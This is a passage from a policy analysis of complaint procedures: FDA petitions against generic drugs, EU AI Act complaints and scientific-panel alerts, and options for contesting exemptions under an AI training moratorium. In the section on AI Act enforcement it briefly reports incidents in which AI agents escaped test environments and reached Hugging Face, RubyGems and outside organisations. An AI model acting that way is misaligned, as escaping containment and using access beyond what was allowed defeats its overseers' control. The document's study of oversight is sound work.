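The FTC sued in February 2017, after Shire, another drug company, had bought ViroPharma. American courts protect the right to petition the government, so a company does not normally break competition law by filing petitions, even if it hopes to hurt a rival. The exception is a sham petition, which has no real basis and serves only to obstruct. The district court rejected Shire's argument that this protection covered ViroPharma's filings, according to the law firm Dechert's commentary *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings*.

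The court dismissed the suit because of its timing. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency sue in federal court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. ViroPharma's filings had ended in 2012, and Shire had given up the drug in 2014. According to RAPS's *Court Dismisses FTC’s Citizen Petition Complaint Against Shire*, the district judge did not think the allegations suggested an imminent violation, particularly as the conduct had stopped almost five years earlier.

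The FTC appealed, arguing that a past violation and a reasonable likelihood of another were enough, since Shire still sold other drugs and could do the same again. Dechert objected that the same was true of any company still in business. In February 2019 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to "stretch Section 13(b) beyond its clear text", according to Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019). The court did not decide whether the filings had been a sham.

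ViroPharma therefore kept whatever it had earned from the delay. To deter abusive complaints, the drafters of a moratorium should let the deciding body penalize abuse after it has ended, because a rival that files complaints only to cause delay will stop once the competitor's model is on the market.

### Section 505(q)

Congress had already tried to limit such delays in September 2007, when ViroPharma's petition was 18 months old. Section 505(q) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers petitions that ask the FDA to act on a pending application for a generic or for certain other drugs with a shortened approval procedure. It has four main parts:

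- Petitioners must swear that they did not delay in filing.
- The FDA must answer within 150 days (180 until 2012), and nothing can extend the deadline, not even the petitioner's consent.
- The FDA may not delay an approval because of a petition unless it determines that public health requires the delay. It then has 30 days to tell the applicant why.
- The FDA may summarily deny a petition if its primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

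The third rule should have ended the practice that the FTC described. It requires officials to find a reason for waiting, which is tolerable for generics because the FDA can withdraw a drug later. A copied AI model cannot be recalled, so a moratorium could apply this rule only after a short automatic pause.

By 2016 the FDA had never used its power to deny a petition summarily, according to Carrier and Minniti. The FDA must find both that the petition was intended to delay a generic drug and that it raises no valid issue, so a single valid scientific question is enough to prevent summary denial. The FCC has also had trouble establishing the motive behind strike petitions.

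A second petition on the same subject can also extend the delay past the deadline. Purdue Pharma petitioned against a generic version of its painkiller OxyContin in July 2012, filed a second petition on the same subject in August, and withdrew the first in October. The FDA denied the second petition 191 days after receiving the first. There is also no way to enforce the deadline against the FDA. Bayer filed a petition about its contraceptive device Mirena one day before the device's only patent expired in December 2015, and at least 260 days later the FDA had not given a substantive answer.

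### Nine in ten denied

Carrier and Minniti examined all 124 section 505(q) petitions filed from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies made up 92% of the petitioners. The FDA had issued 109 substantive decisions by August 2016, which Carrier and Minniti count as 100 denials and nine grants. Carrier and Daryl Wander had earlier found a denial rate of 81% for 2001 to 2010, though for a broader set of petitions.

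The 92% denial rate depends partly on judgement. In 23 decisions the FDA granted some requests and denied others, and Carrier and Minniti classed 17 of these as "essentially denied". For example, the FDA refused to require more tests of generic versions of the eye drug Restasis but agreed to disclose its testing methods. Their classification seems fair, but counting every partial grant as a success would raise the petitioners' success rate to 24%, or 26 cases.

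The study identified 129 brand-name products that the petitions protected. For 50 of them (39%), the petition came within six months of the expiry of a patent or of a period in which the law bars competitors. The FDA denied 49 of those 50 requests. The average petition grew from 14 pages in 2011 to 32 in 2015, but longer petitions did no better. Only one of the 31 longer-than-average petitions that the FDA decided succeeded.

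The timing is suspicious but doesn't establish bad faith. A generic comes closest to approval around patent expiry, so a company with a sincere concern would also file then. Some drugs have many patents, and the study counts a petition as late if it was filed near the expiry of any one of them. The denial rate for these petitions is stronger evidence of bad faith, because a company with real concerns should be right more than once in 50 attempts.

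Teva filed eight petitions against generic versions of its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, which brought in about $3 billion a year. The FDA denied all eight. The last was 133 pages long, but the agency denied it in only 15 days and approved the generic the same day. Officials can evidently respond quickly to a petition that repeats arguments they have already answered.

### The fall after 2018

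The 2007 law did not reduce the number of petitions at first. Carrier and Wander found that the yearly average rose from 27 to 34 after it passed. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, which covers the year to September 2023, gives the outcome of every section 505(q) petition since. Grouped by period, they are:

| Fiscal years | Petitions resolved | Per year | Denied | Granted | Granted in part | Withdrawn |
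|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 97 | 19 | 62 | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| 2013–2018 | 134 | 22 | 98 | 3 | 28 | 5 |
| 2019–2023 | 34 | 7 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Citeline's *Citizen Petitions Targeting ANDAs Recede, But Concerns Over Resources Remain* reports that the FDA received 15 new petitions in fiscal year 2015 and four in 2023. It attributes part of the fall to guidance that the FDA drafted in October 2018 and finalized in September 2019. The guidance lists signs that a petition is meant to delay a generic drug, and says the FDA will refer such petitions to the FTC and mention them in its reports to Congress.

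The threat may have worked without the FDA carrying it out, since the agency identified no such petition in fiscal year 2023. But the guidance also sets out which petitions the FDA considers subject to section 505(q), so some of the fall may come from a change in what the agency counts.

The FDA has reported few delays caused by petitions. An earlier FDA report counted nine petitions that had delayed ten approvals between 2008 and 2015. In fiscal year 2023, the FDA approved 841 applications and attributed no delays to petitions.

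Carrier and Minniti consider the FDA's definition of delay too narrow, and the acne drug Doryx illustrates their objection. In September 2011 its maker, Warner Chilcott, asked the FDA not to approve any 150 mg generic tablet that had one dividing groove instead of two. Warner Chilcott had itself sold a one-groove tablet until the FDA approved its two-groove version that month. The FDA denied the petition 138 days later and gave its competitor Mylan final approval the same day. The FDA's reports list no delayed approvals for the fiscal year of that denial, when it also approved generic Vancocin.

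When the FDA denies a petition and approves the generic drug on the same day, the timing can also help the petitioner in court. In 2016 the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a claim that a different petition was a sham. It reasoned that the FDA's guidance on these petitions weakened any inference of abuse from that timing.

### Petitions that the FDA granted

Some petitions by drug companies had merit. In May 2011 Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark Generics asked the FDA not to approve certain oxycodone painkillers unless the active ingredient met limits on impurities that might damage DNA. The FDA had been trying to reduce these impurities since 2002, and two earlier petitions had raised the subject. In November the agency agreed to require either the limits or toxicology studies showing that the impurities were unlikely to cause cancer or mutations. It refused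 the companies' other requests, including one that every product match the original's impurity profile.

Only one of the 50 petitions filed close to an expiry date succeeded. It also concerned impurities, in generic versions of Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, and the FDA decided that applicants should supply data on the impurities. A rule that dismissed every petition filed near an expiry date would have excluded this one.

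Mylan's petition over the EpiPen, its injector for severe allergic reactions, is harder to classify. Mylan filed it in January 2015, about five months before a legal settlement allowed Teva to launch a generic. In May, weeks before the FDA's deadline, Mylan added a 48-page study suggesting that patients would misuse Teva's device. Carrier and Minniti present this as an abuse of the process. But the FDA turned down Teva's application in spring 2016, so some doubt about the product was justified, whatever Mylan's motive.

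All nine successful petitions in the study came from companies that Carrier and Minniti class as brand-name firms. The FDA decided six petitions from generic makers and interest groups and denied them all. Those numbers are too small to show that NGOs argue badly, and NGOs may achieve more through petitions outside section 505(q). In May 2015, for example, public health researchers at the City University of New York petitioned for a change to a contraceptive's label.

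Petitions like theirs have no 150-day deadline, and the FDA has repeatedly told Congress that this puts them at a disadvantage. The agency must put section 505(q) petitions ahead of others that raise safety concerns, and it has met the deadline partly by taking staff away from other petitions. Congress set the deadline to protect generic makers from delay, but it also gave brand-name companies' objections priority. A body handling complaints about AI exemptions could avoid this by setting the same deadline for all complaints, or by ranking them by the seriousness of the danger they describe.

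## The EU AI Act: complaints by the public and business customers, alerts by scientists

The European Union's AI Act applies to many of the companies that a moratorium would restrict, and it lets outsiders complain about them. European regulators have wide discretion over what they do with a complaint, whereas the FDA has to rule on every citizen petition.

The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Some rules cover AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. These rules are strictest for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Other rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. National market surveillance authorities, which check goods on sale, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises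 the general-purpose models. It also supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

### Complaints by any person

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. Complainants don't have to show that the breach affected them, so the patients' organisation, the university researcher and the rival firm could all complain. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* quotes the same wording from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, so this year's amendments left the right in place.

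Under the AI Act, authorities must take complaints into account when they carry out market surveillance and handle them under their own procedures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*. The article sets no deadline, and the authority has no duty to reach a decision or give reasons. The law firm Steptoe, in a note on Mondaq, calls the Act's rights limited compared with those under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, people whose complaint goes unanswered for three months can take the regulator to court.

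The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises. Complainants must give their names, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged breach, according to the European Commission. The Office keeps complaints confidential and tells complainants if the matter is outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority. People who work with an AI company can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

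The form cannot be used to report alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model developers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. An NGO can therefore use the form to report a chatbot that conceals that it is a machine, but not to report that the developer of the underlying model skipped safety tests.

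### Complaints by business customers

The formal right to complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 belongs to downstream providers, companies that build an AI model into a system of their own. Under Article 89, they must describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why they think the developer broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also asks them to explain why they qualify as downstream providers. The Commission promises to examine complaints but does not have to open an inquiry. Mondaq suggests that a well-supported complaint could give the AI Office the factual basis for one.

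Business customers are useful witnesses because they receive technical information from the developer and see how the model behaves in practice. But they depend on the developer for access to the model, so they risk retaliation, as Viasat did when it petitioned against SpaceX. The Commission's promise of confidentiality offers some protection, but a complaint about documents that only one customer received would identify that customer.

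Some rivals could probably use this channel too. The definition of a downstream provider, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, includes companies that build on their own models. The Commission's guidance describes complainants as companies that use another provider's model, but Article 89 does not state that the complaint must concern that model. A developer that used an outside model in one minor product might therefore be able to complain about any competitor. The patients' organisation and the researcher could not complain unless they also built AI products.

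### Alerts by the scientific panel

Article 90 lets a panel of 60 independent experts, recruited by the Commission to advise on the Act, send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel can do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the stricter duties on advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 90* summarises both grounds.

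The panel can report a model that looks dangerous even if it complies with every rule, whereas complainants under Articles 85 and 89 must argue that someone broke a rule. The researcher's worry about the medical model would fit this kind of report.

The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information the panel gathered itself. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* gives the voting rule as a simple majority of the members, which is at least 31 of the 60. The drafters chose a majority because an alert could have serious consequences for a developer. An expert who was sure of a danger would have to persuade 30 colleagues. Article 90 gives researchers outside the panel no formal right to submit evidence to the panel.

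After an alert, the Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then use its powers over the model or do nothing. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Article 92 allows a direct evaluation on two grounds, an alert or a developer's insufficient answers to a request for information. The AI Office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Developers that obstruct the evaluation face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

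Panel members serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than three members, according to the European Commission. Most are academics, and the others work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a member.

The panel's independence from AI companies is easier to defend than its independence from the Commission. The Commission chose the panel's members, whereas the Aarhus Committee's members are elected. One panel member, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, a post the Office announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

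### The Act's own exemptions

High-risk systems must normally pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority can let a particular system onto its country's market before the assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, and the exemption lasts for a limited period.

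The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If none does, the exemption counts as justified. If one objects, the Commission consults the member state and the companies concerned and decides whether the exemption is justified. Outsiders have no formal role in this procedure. Article 46 has the criteria and the time limit that the exemption clause in MIRI's draft lacks, but both provisions rely on governments to object.

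An NGO could still use Article 85 to argue that an exempted system breaks the Act, but its complaint would usually go to the authority that had just concluded the opposite. The viewers of WLBT had the same problem with the FCC until they went to court.

Nobody can yet say how governments will use Article 46. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Authorities cannot waive an assessment until the duty to carry it out applies, even if Article 46 formally takes effect earlier.

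### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties. The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday.

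The Office sent developers of advanced models requests for information about security, independent testing and how they monitor models in use. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission treats such requests as a step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

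It is less clear whether the companies must answer the requests. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, with fines for ignoring them. But the Office titled them "Simple request for information", and Mondaq says that under the Act's parallel rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, thinks the requests were less simple than their title suggests.

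In October Euronews reported that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Office wrote to the companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These letters may be the August requests, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the same subjects.

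No published account attributes any of these requests to a complaint or an alert. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and AI that improves itself, but no alert. The Office treats complaints as confidential, so the public cannot tell how many it has received or what it has done with them. Researchers could measure the success of tariff objections and drug petitions only because the agencies published the filings or their outcomes.

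Companies' own disclosures are an unreliable substitute for complaints and alerts. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an NGO concerned with AI risk, says in the article that information requests are a necessary first step but are not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

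The Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Agence Europe reported that it had 140 earlier in the year, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. An anonymous EU official admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology. That risk is a reason to give complainants a right to a reasoned answer, which they could challenge if politics had influenced it.

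### A training run that never reaches the market

A moratorium would restrict training itself, whereas most duties under the AI Act apply only when a company places a product on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before marketing them. The lawyer Stijn Huijts concludes that internal research models and pre-release tests generally fall outside the Act.

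The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus.

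The disagreement may matter less for a model that eventually goes on sale, because the developer's duties could extend back to its training. It matters most for a model that stays inside the company. According to Regnier, the regulator could act on such a model after a loss of control, but an objection to a training run is useful mainly before the run starts.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes two ways the law could cover internal models. A developer might place a model on the market, in the legal sense, by building it into an AI system for its own use. Or courts might read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the developer's own business. Either argument could cover a company that used the medical model to design its own drugs. Neither would clearly cover a training run that produced a model nobody used, although thieves could still copy it.

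The complaint channels would be of little use before such a run. The Article 85 form does not cover the duties of model developers, and the Article 89 channel covers only models on the EU market. An alert from the scientific panel has the best chance, because the panel need not allege a breach. But Article 90 also refers to a "general-purpose AI model", and the definition of that term leaves out research models, so the panel would need the Commission's broad reading to prevail. The panel would also have to learn of the run in time.

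If the drafters of a moratorium copied the AI Act's complaint channels unchanged, a company could escape complaints about an exempted training run by keeping the model to itself. The drafters could prevent this by creating a right to complain as soon as a company applies for an exemption, before it trains or sells the model.

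## The cases compared, and what they imply for AI exemptions

The eight cases differ most in who may complain and in what a successful complaint achieves.

| Case | Who may complain | Entry test | Complaints a year | Time to decide | Success rate | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus Committee | Any member of the public | Not anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable | About 10 | 4 to 10 years | Unclear; 35% end without findings | Recommendation to the state; permit stands |
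| US suits over methyl bromide | Anyone with an injury | Injury, cause and remedy | Two suits in all | Under 2 years for the first | 0 of 2 | Court can overturn the exemption rule |
| EU state aid | Parties whose interests the aid may affect | Specific effect on the complainant | Unknown | 1 to 6 years in court | 3 of 10 early Ryanair cases | Commission examines the aid again |
| FCC petitions to deny | Party in interest | Specific facts, often sworn | Unknown | 33 months in *Star Wireless* | Unknown | Hearing or refusal |
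| Starmind | Party in interest | As above | 3 petitions | Under 9 months | 0 of 3 blocked the licence | Conditions, possibly |
| US tariff exclusions | US metal producers | Can supply the product, normally within 8 weeks | About 20,000 | 143 to 270 days on average | 82% for steel, 47% for aluminium | Importer pays the tariff |
| FDA petitions on generics | Any interested person | Sworn statement that the petitioner did not delay | 7 to 22 | 150-day limit | 8% | More tests, or no approval |
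| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Grounds to believe someone broke the Act | Unpublished | No deadline | Unpublished | Authority takes it into account |

Many of these figures are not comparable. A complaint to the Aarhus Committee is a full legal case, whereas a tariff objection was a form, and a producer might file a dozen for different sizes of the same pipe. The cases also define success differently. The tariff figures count every refusal that followed an objection as a success, even if the importer had also given the wrong tariff code. Ryanair's victories sent decisions back to officials who could approve the aid again.

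The Aarhus figure of 35% comes from Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*, a post by London barristers, some of whom have represented the British government before the Committee. The figure combines complaints that the Committee found inadmissible with those it closed without findings.

Complaint procedures that are open to anyone tend to have less power over the outcome. Anyone can use the Aarhus procedure or Article 85, but neither leads directly to the withdrawal of a permission. Tariff objections could decide the outcome, but only American producers could file them. The FDA's procedure was open to anyone and could in practice delay approvals, but most petitions against generics came from brand-name drug companies.

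### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) offers a theory of why a government might want outsiders to complain. It asks why the US Congress seemed to spend so little effort checking on federal agencies, and it distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrols", Congress itself inspects a sample of an agency's work. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and object to them, and steps in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was right to prefer alarms, because patrols waste time on decisions that trouble nobody and because complainants do much of the checking themselves.

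The Aarhus record fits this theory well, since the public had filed 210 complaints by the time governments had made three submissions. The Lufthansa case also fits it well, since rivals exposed the Commission's pricing error.

But an alarm works only if somebody responds to it, as a court did in the WLBT case. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that good procedures reduce the need for individual legislators to intervene in agency decisions but do not remove it. The same is true of treaties. After the Aarhus parties postponed their decision on the finding against the United Kingdom, the Committee asked for a plan of action in April 2026. According to Landmark Chambers, the British government replied that it would not be appropriate to supply one because the parties had not endorsed the finding.

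Alarms also have to be informative. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a disagreement between scholars who think that delegating to expert officials amounts to giving up control and others who think oversight is sufficient. The tariff exclusions support the first group on one point. Commerce received thousands of alarms and compared the two sides' submissions to judge whether American producers could supply the metal. But it did not independently verify the companies' claims, so it could mistake a false alarm for a true one.

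An AI training run is harder to police through complaints, because outsiders may see nothing wrong until the model is finished. Routine inspection, which MIRI's draft provides for, therefore has to come first, and complaints can then catch mistakes in the inspectors' conclusions.

### A seat for public interest groups

In *Tripartism*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that officials and companies that deal with each other for years learn to cooperate, which makes regulation easier but capture more likely. The usual remedies for capture are to limit officials' discretion, rotate staff and give an agency several industries to regulate, but these also discourage cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead give public interest groups a formal role, with access to the regulator's information, a place in negotiations and the same right as the regulator to take legal action. A group could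 then object if the regulator and the company made a bad deal.

They conclude that some forms of capture are desirable and that the aim should be to prevent the harmful ones.

WLBT is good evidence for a formal role, because the church beat a regulator that favoured the station. However, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better. A public interest group has its own donors and aims. The FCC had to limit what petitioners could receive for withdrawing because some people would have sold their objections.

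Somebody must also choose which group joins the negotiations. Developers of medical models might fund a patients' organisation and then welcome it as a participant. An NGO that opposes all frontier training would have little to negotiate about. The cooperation that Ayres and Braithwaite want to preserve requires a group that can accept some exemptions, and the deciding body would be tempted to pick one that accepts nearly all of them.

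### Design one: states only

MIRI's draft leaves disputes to governments, which have inspectors and intelligence services and which made the bargain. A states-only rule prevents an NGO opposed to all frontier AI from contesting every exemption to undo that bargain. The objection is that states rarely complain about each other, so an NGO with a sound case would probably find no government to take it up. When two governments share the job of checking, each may also leave it to the other.

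Researchers could still contribute, because a government can hire them and clear them to read secret files. But officials who favour a national company's project have little reason to hire its strongest critics.

The rule makes most sense for rival firms, since it would spare the technical body a flood like that of the tariff objections. Rivals would still lobby in private, though. Interested parties lobbied the Commerce Department privately even though they had a formal procedure, and companies without one would have even more reason to.

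### Design two: filing through a willing state

Outsiders could take their evidence to any state in the agreement, which would decide whether to file a complaint in its own name. An NGO would need only one sympathetic government, and under MIRI's draft the accused state would have to respond within days. But filing would harm the sympathetic government's diplomatic relations, and a small state would have more to fear than the EU, which might itself hesitate to confront American AI companies.

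A state that has no AI industry and needs technical advice might be receptive to a researcher's complaint. But access would depend on personal contacts, so a scientist who knew no diplomats might never get a hearing.

The argument for having governments screen rival firms' complaints is that a government would drop weak ones to protect its own credibility. The argument against seems stronger, because governments readily take up the causes of their own companies, whose jobs and taxes they depend on, much as European governments rescued their own airlines in 2020. Screening meant to select serious complaints could therefore let through those of rival firms and block those of NGOs.

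### Design three: an expert panel

A panel of independent scientists could read every complaint and forward the serious ones to the deciding body, which would have to give a reasoned answer. The closest model is the EU AI Act's scientific panel, although it issues alerts on its own initiative and outsiders have no formal right to submit evidence to it.

Researchers would gain most from this design. Other scientists can recognise a technical error whoever reports it, and the researcher would not have to prove an injury. The voting rule could still block their complaints, because the AI Act's panel needs 31 votes out of 60 and an early warning is often a minority opinion. A panel that only screens complaints could use a lower threshold and forward any that five members thought deserved an answer.

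An NGO would benefit because it would only need to show that the deciding body had left an important question open. But some of its objections would be about values, such as whether a better cancer model is worth a small risk to everyone. Scientists might set these aside as outside their field, much as the FCC set aside the environmental objections to Starmind.

A panel could test rivals' claims, for example by running the existing model that a rival says makes the exemption unnecessary. But independent testers would be hard to find, because few people understand frontier training and have no ties to a company that does it. The panel might therefore include former employees of the rival or the applicant.

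### Design four: open access, with penalties for abuse

Under this design anyone could file a complaint, and the deciding body would punish bad faith. NGOs have their best argument for it in the WLBT case, where the FCC, the natural gatekeeper, had kept viewers out of the proceeding. Suitable penalties are hard to find, because an NGO has no exemption to lose and a fine large enough to deter a rich group would keep a poor one from filing.

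A researcher who belongs to no organisation could also file, which matters because expertise does not depend on membership. But an individual is also the easiest complainant to punish, through a lawsuit or an employer. The Aarhus parties faced a similar problem and in 2021 agreed on a rapid response mechanism for people harassed or penalised for using their rights under the Convention. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain that its Special Rapporteur, Michel Forst, can approach governments, publicise cases and issue a protection measure that requires a state to stop the harassment. According to Bechtel, NGOs had wanted the mechanism for situations that the slower Committee could not address.

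Rival firms have expertise, money and, often, exemptions of their own to lose, so penalties could deter them. But officials struggle to prove a complainant's motive, as the FCC and the FDA found. It would be easier to penalize false statements or arguments that the body had already answered.

It should also cover complaints that companies withdraw. The Mercatus Center's *Commerce Should Improve the Objection Process* reports that metal producers often filed many objections as soon as requests appeared and later withdrew some. Every objection, including those withdrawn, imposed costs on the manufacturers that needed the metal.

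### Contesting a secret

All four designs depend on somebody knowing enough to object. Developers will claim trade secrecy, as the holders of methyl bromide stocks did, and governments will classify some details of training. A moratorium adds another reason for secrecy. MIRI's draft restricts research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, and publishing an exempted company's methods could spread that knowledge.

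Much of the information about an AI exemption could still be public. The Aarhus Convention allows authorities to withhold information on grounds such as national defence and commercial confidentiality, but Schneider and Andrusevych list limits on this power. Authorities must weigh the public interest, release the parts of a document that are not secret, and give written reasons for refusing a request.

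A notice for each AI exemption could state the developer, the purpose, the computing budget to the nearest power of ten, the safety tests and their results, the conditions and the expiry date. Publishing this would not reveal to competitors how to train the model. Amazon found the gaps in SpaceX's application by comparing it with the FCC's published requirements, and an NGO could check an exemption notice in the same way.

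Public summaries can cover some of what remains confidential. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that any tariff objector claiming to have confidential business information summarize it publicly on the form. Companies have reason to keep such summaries vague or leave them out. The AI Office, for example, found that more than 30 companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A deciding body would have the most influence before it grants an exemption, when it could refuse to consider an application without an adequate summary.

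Some complaints depend on details that no summary can contain, so a cleared reviewer must examine them. In American anti-dumping cases, which concern unfairly cheap imports, outside lawyers can read a competitor's confidential figures under a protective order that bars them from sharing the figures with their client. The AI Office can use members of its scientific panel in a similar way. Under a moratorium, a cleared scientist could examine the file on a complainant's behalf and report only whether the complaint had substance. NGOs and researchers could rely on this process. Rivals should have no other access to the file, because otherwise they would complain in order to read it.

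The weak point is the clearance, because if Washington and Beijing granted it, the governments that had let the exemption pass would choose who could examine that exemption. A standing list of examiners, agreed before any dispute and open to NGO nominations, would reduce the problem without removing it. It would also provide much less than the full access that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

### The caseload

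The average number of open cases equals the number of complaints the body accepts each year multiplied by the average number of years it takes to decide one. This is Little's law from queueing theory, and it holds if the body closes cases as fast as it accepts them.

Suppose the technical body grants 300 exemptions a year, outsiders contest 10% of them, screening accepts half of the complaints, and each takes 1.5 years. That makes 30 complaints, 15 accepted cases and 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 open at any time. All four inputs are assumptions. The table keeps the 300 exemptions and replaces the other inputs with figures from the cases where they exist:

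| Rates taken from | Contested | Accepted | Years each | Open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 10% | 50% | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Aarhus Committee | 10% (assumed) | 65% | 9 | 176 |
| Tariff exclusions, early | 23% | 100% (assumed) | 0.74 | 51 |
| Tariff exclusions, 2019–2021 | 31% | 100% (assumed) | 0.39 | 36 |
| FDA's 150-day limit | 10% (assumed) | 100% | 0.41 | 12 |
| Starmind | 100% | 100% (assumed) | 0.72 | 217 |

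The early contest rate comes from BIS (2020). By 23 March 2020, the agency had received 179,128 requests, recorded objections to 33,297 of them and rejected 34,970. The later rate and the waiting time come from GAO.

The FDA row has the fewest open cases, although it assumes no screening. A body that answered every complaint within 150 days would have about half as many open as one that rejected every second complaint and took 18 months over the others. But a deadline helps only if the body has enough staff to meet it, and the FDA met its own partly by taking people off other petitions. Even at the FCC's pace, the body would have 217 disputes open if every exemption were as controversial as Starmind's million satellites.

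For the Aarhus Committee, with ten complaints a year, 65% accepted and nine years per case, the formula gives about 59 open cases. The actual number should be at most about 46, since the Committee had received 210 complaints, 35% of complaints end without findings, and it has made more than 90 findings. The formula's estimate is too high partly because earlier cases took less time.

The Committee also does not meet the formula's condition, because it accepts six or seven complaints a year and makes only four or five findings, so its backlog grows by about two a year. To stop this, it would have to turn away more than half of all complaints instead of about a third, or find more staff. Landmark Chambers' *The Compliance Committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies* argues that it will have to become more selective. In 2025, governments asked the Committee to look for ways to handle its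 workload, and proposals so far include summary decisions on admissibility.

More money would also help, but governments that face complaints control the budget. According to *Call for action to address critical funding needed*, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Spain were together about $1.2 million short of the contributions suggested for 2026 in a draft that the parties had declined to adopt. An AI body could charge applicants instead. A fee of $50,000 on each of 300 exemptions a year would raise $15 million annually, which the body could set aside for reviews so that no government could cut off their funding.

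### When a complaint is worth hearing

A class of complaint is worth hearing if p × L is greater than c + D, where p is the chance that a complaint exposes a bad exemption, L is the loss that the review then avoids, c is the cost of the review, and D is the cost of delaying the project.

If reviewing a rival's complaint against a medical model costs $300,000 and delays training by three months, and each month of delay costs patients and the developer $2 million, then c + D is $6.3 million. If a bad exemption leads to a poisoning that costs $400 million, such complaints are worth hearing when p is above 6.3 ÷ 400, or about 1.6%.

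Carrier and Minniti found that one in 50 of the drug petitions filed close to an expiry date succeeded. If rivals' complaints succeeded as often, p × L would be $8 million and the class would narrowly pass. If the review took six months, c + D would rise to $12.3 million and the class would fail. A two-week pause would lower the success rate needed to pass to about 0.3%. With no pause, D would disappear, but most of L might disappear too, because a review that ends after someone has copied the model prevents little.

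The value of p is hard to estimate. Tariff objectors won 82% of contested steel cases, but nobody knows how many of those exclusions should have been refused. The value of p also changes once the channel opens. A rival profits from D, so it has a reason to file even when it knows that the exemption is sound, and every such filing lowers p.

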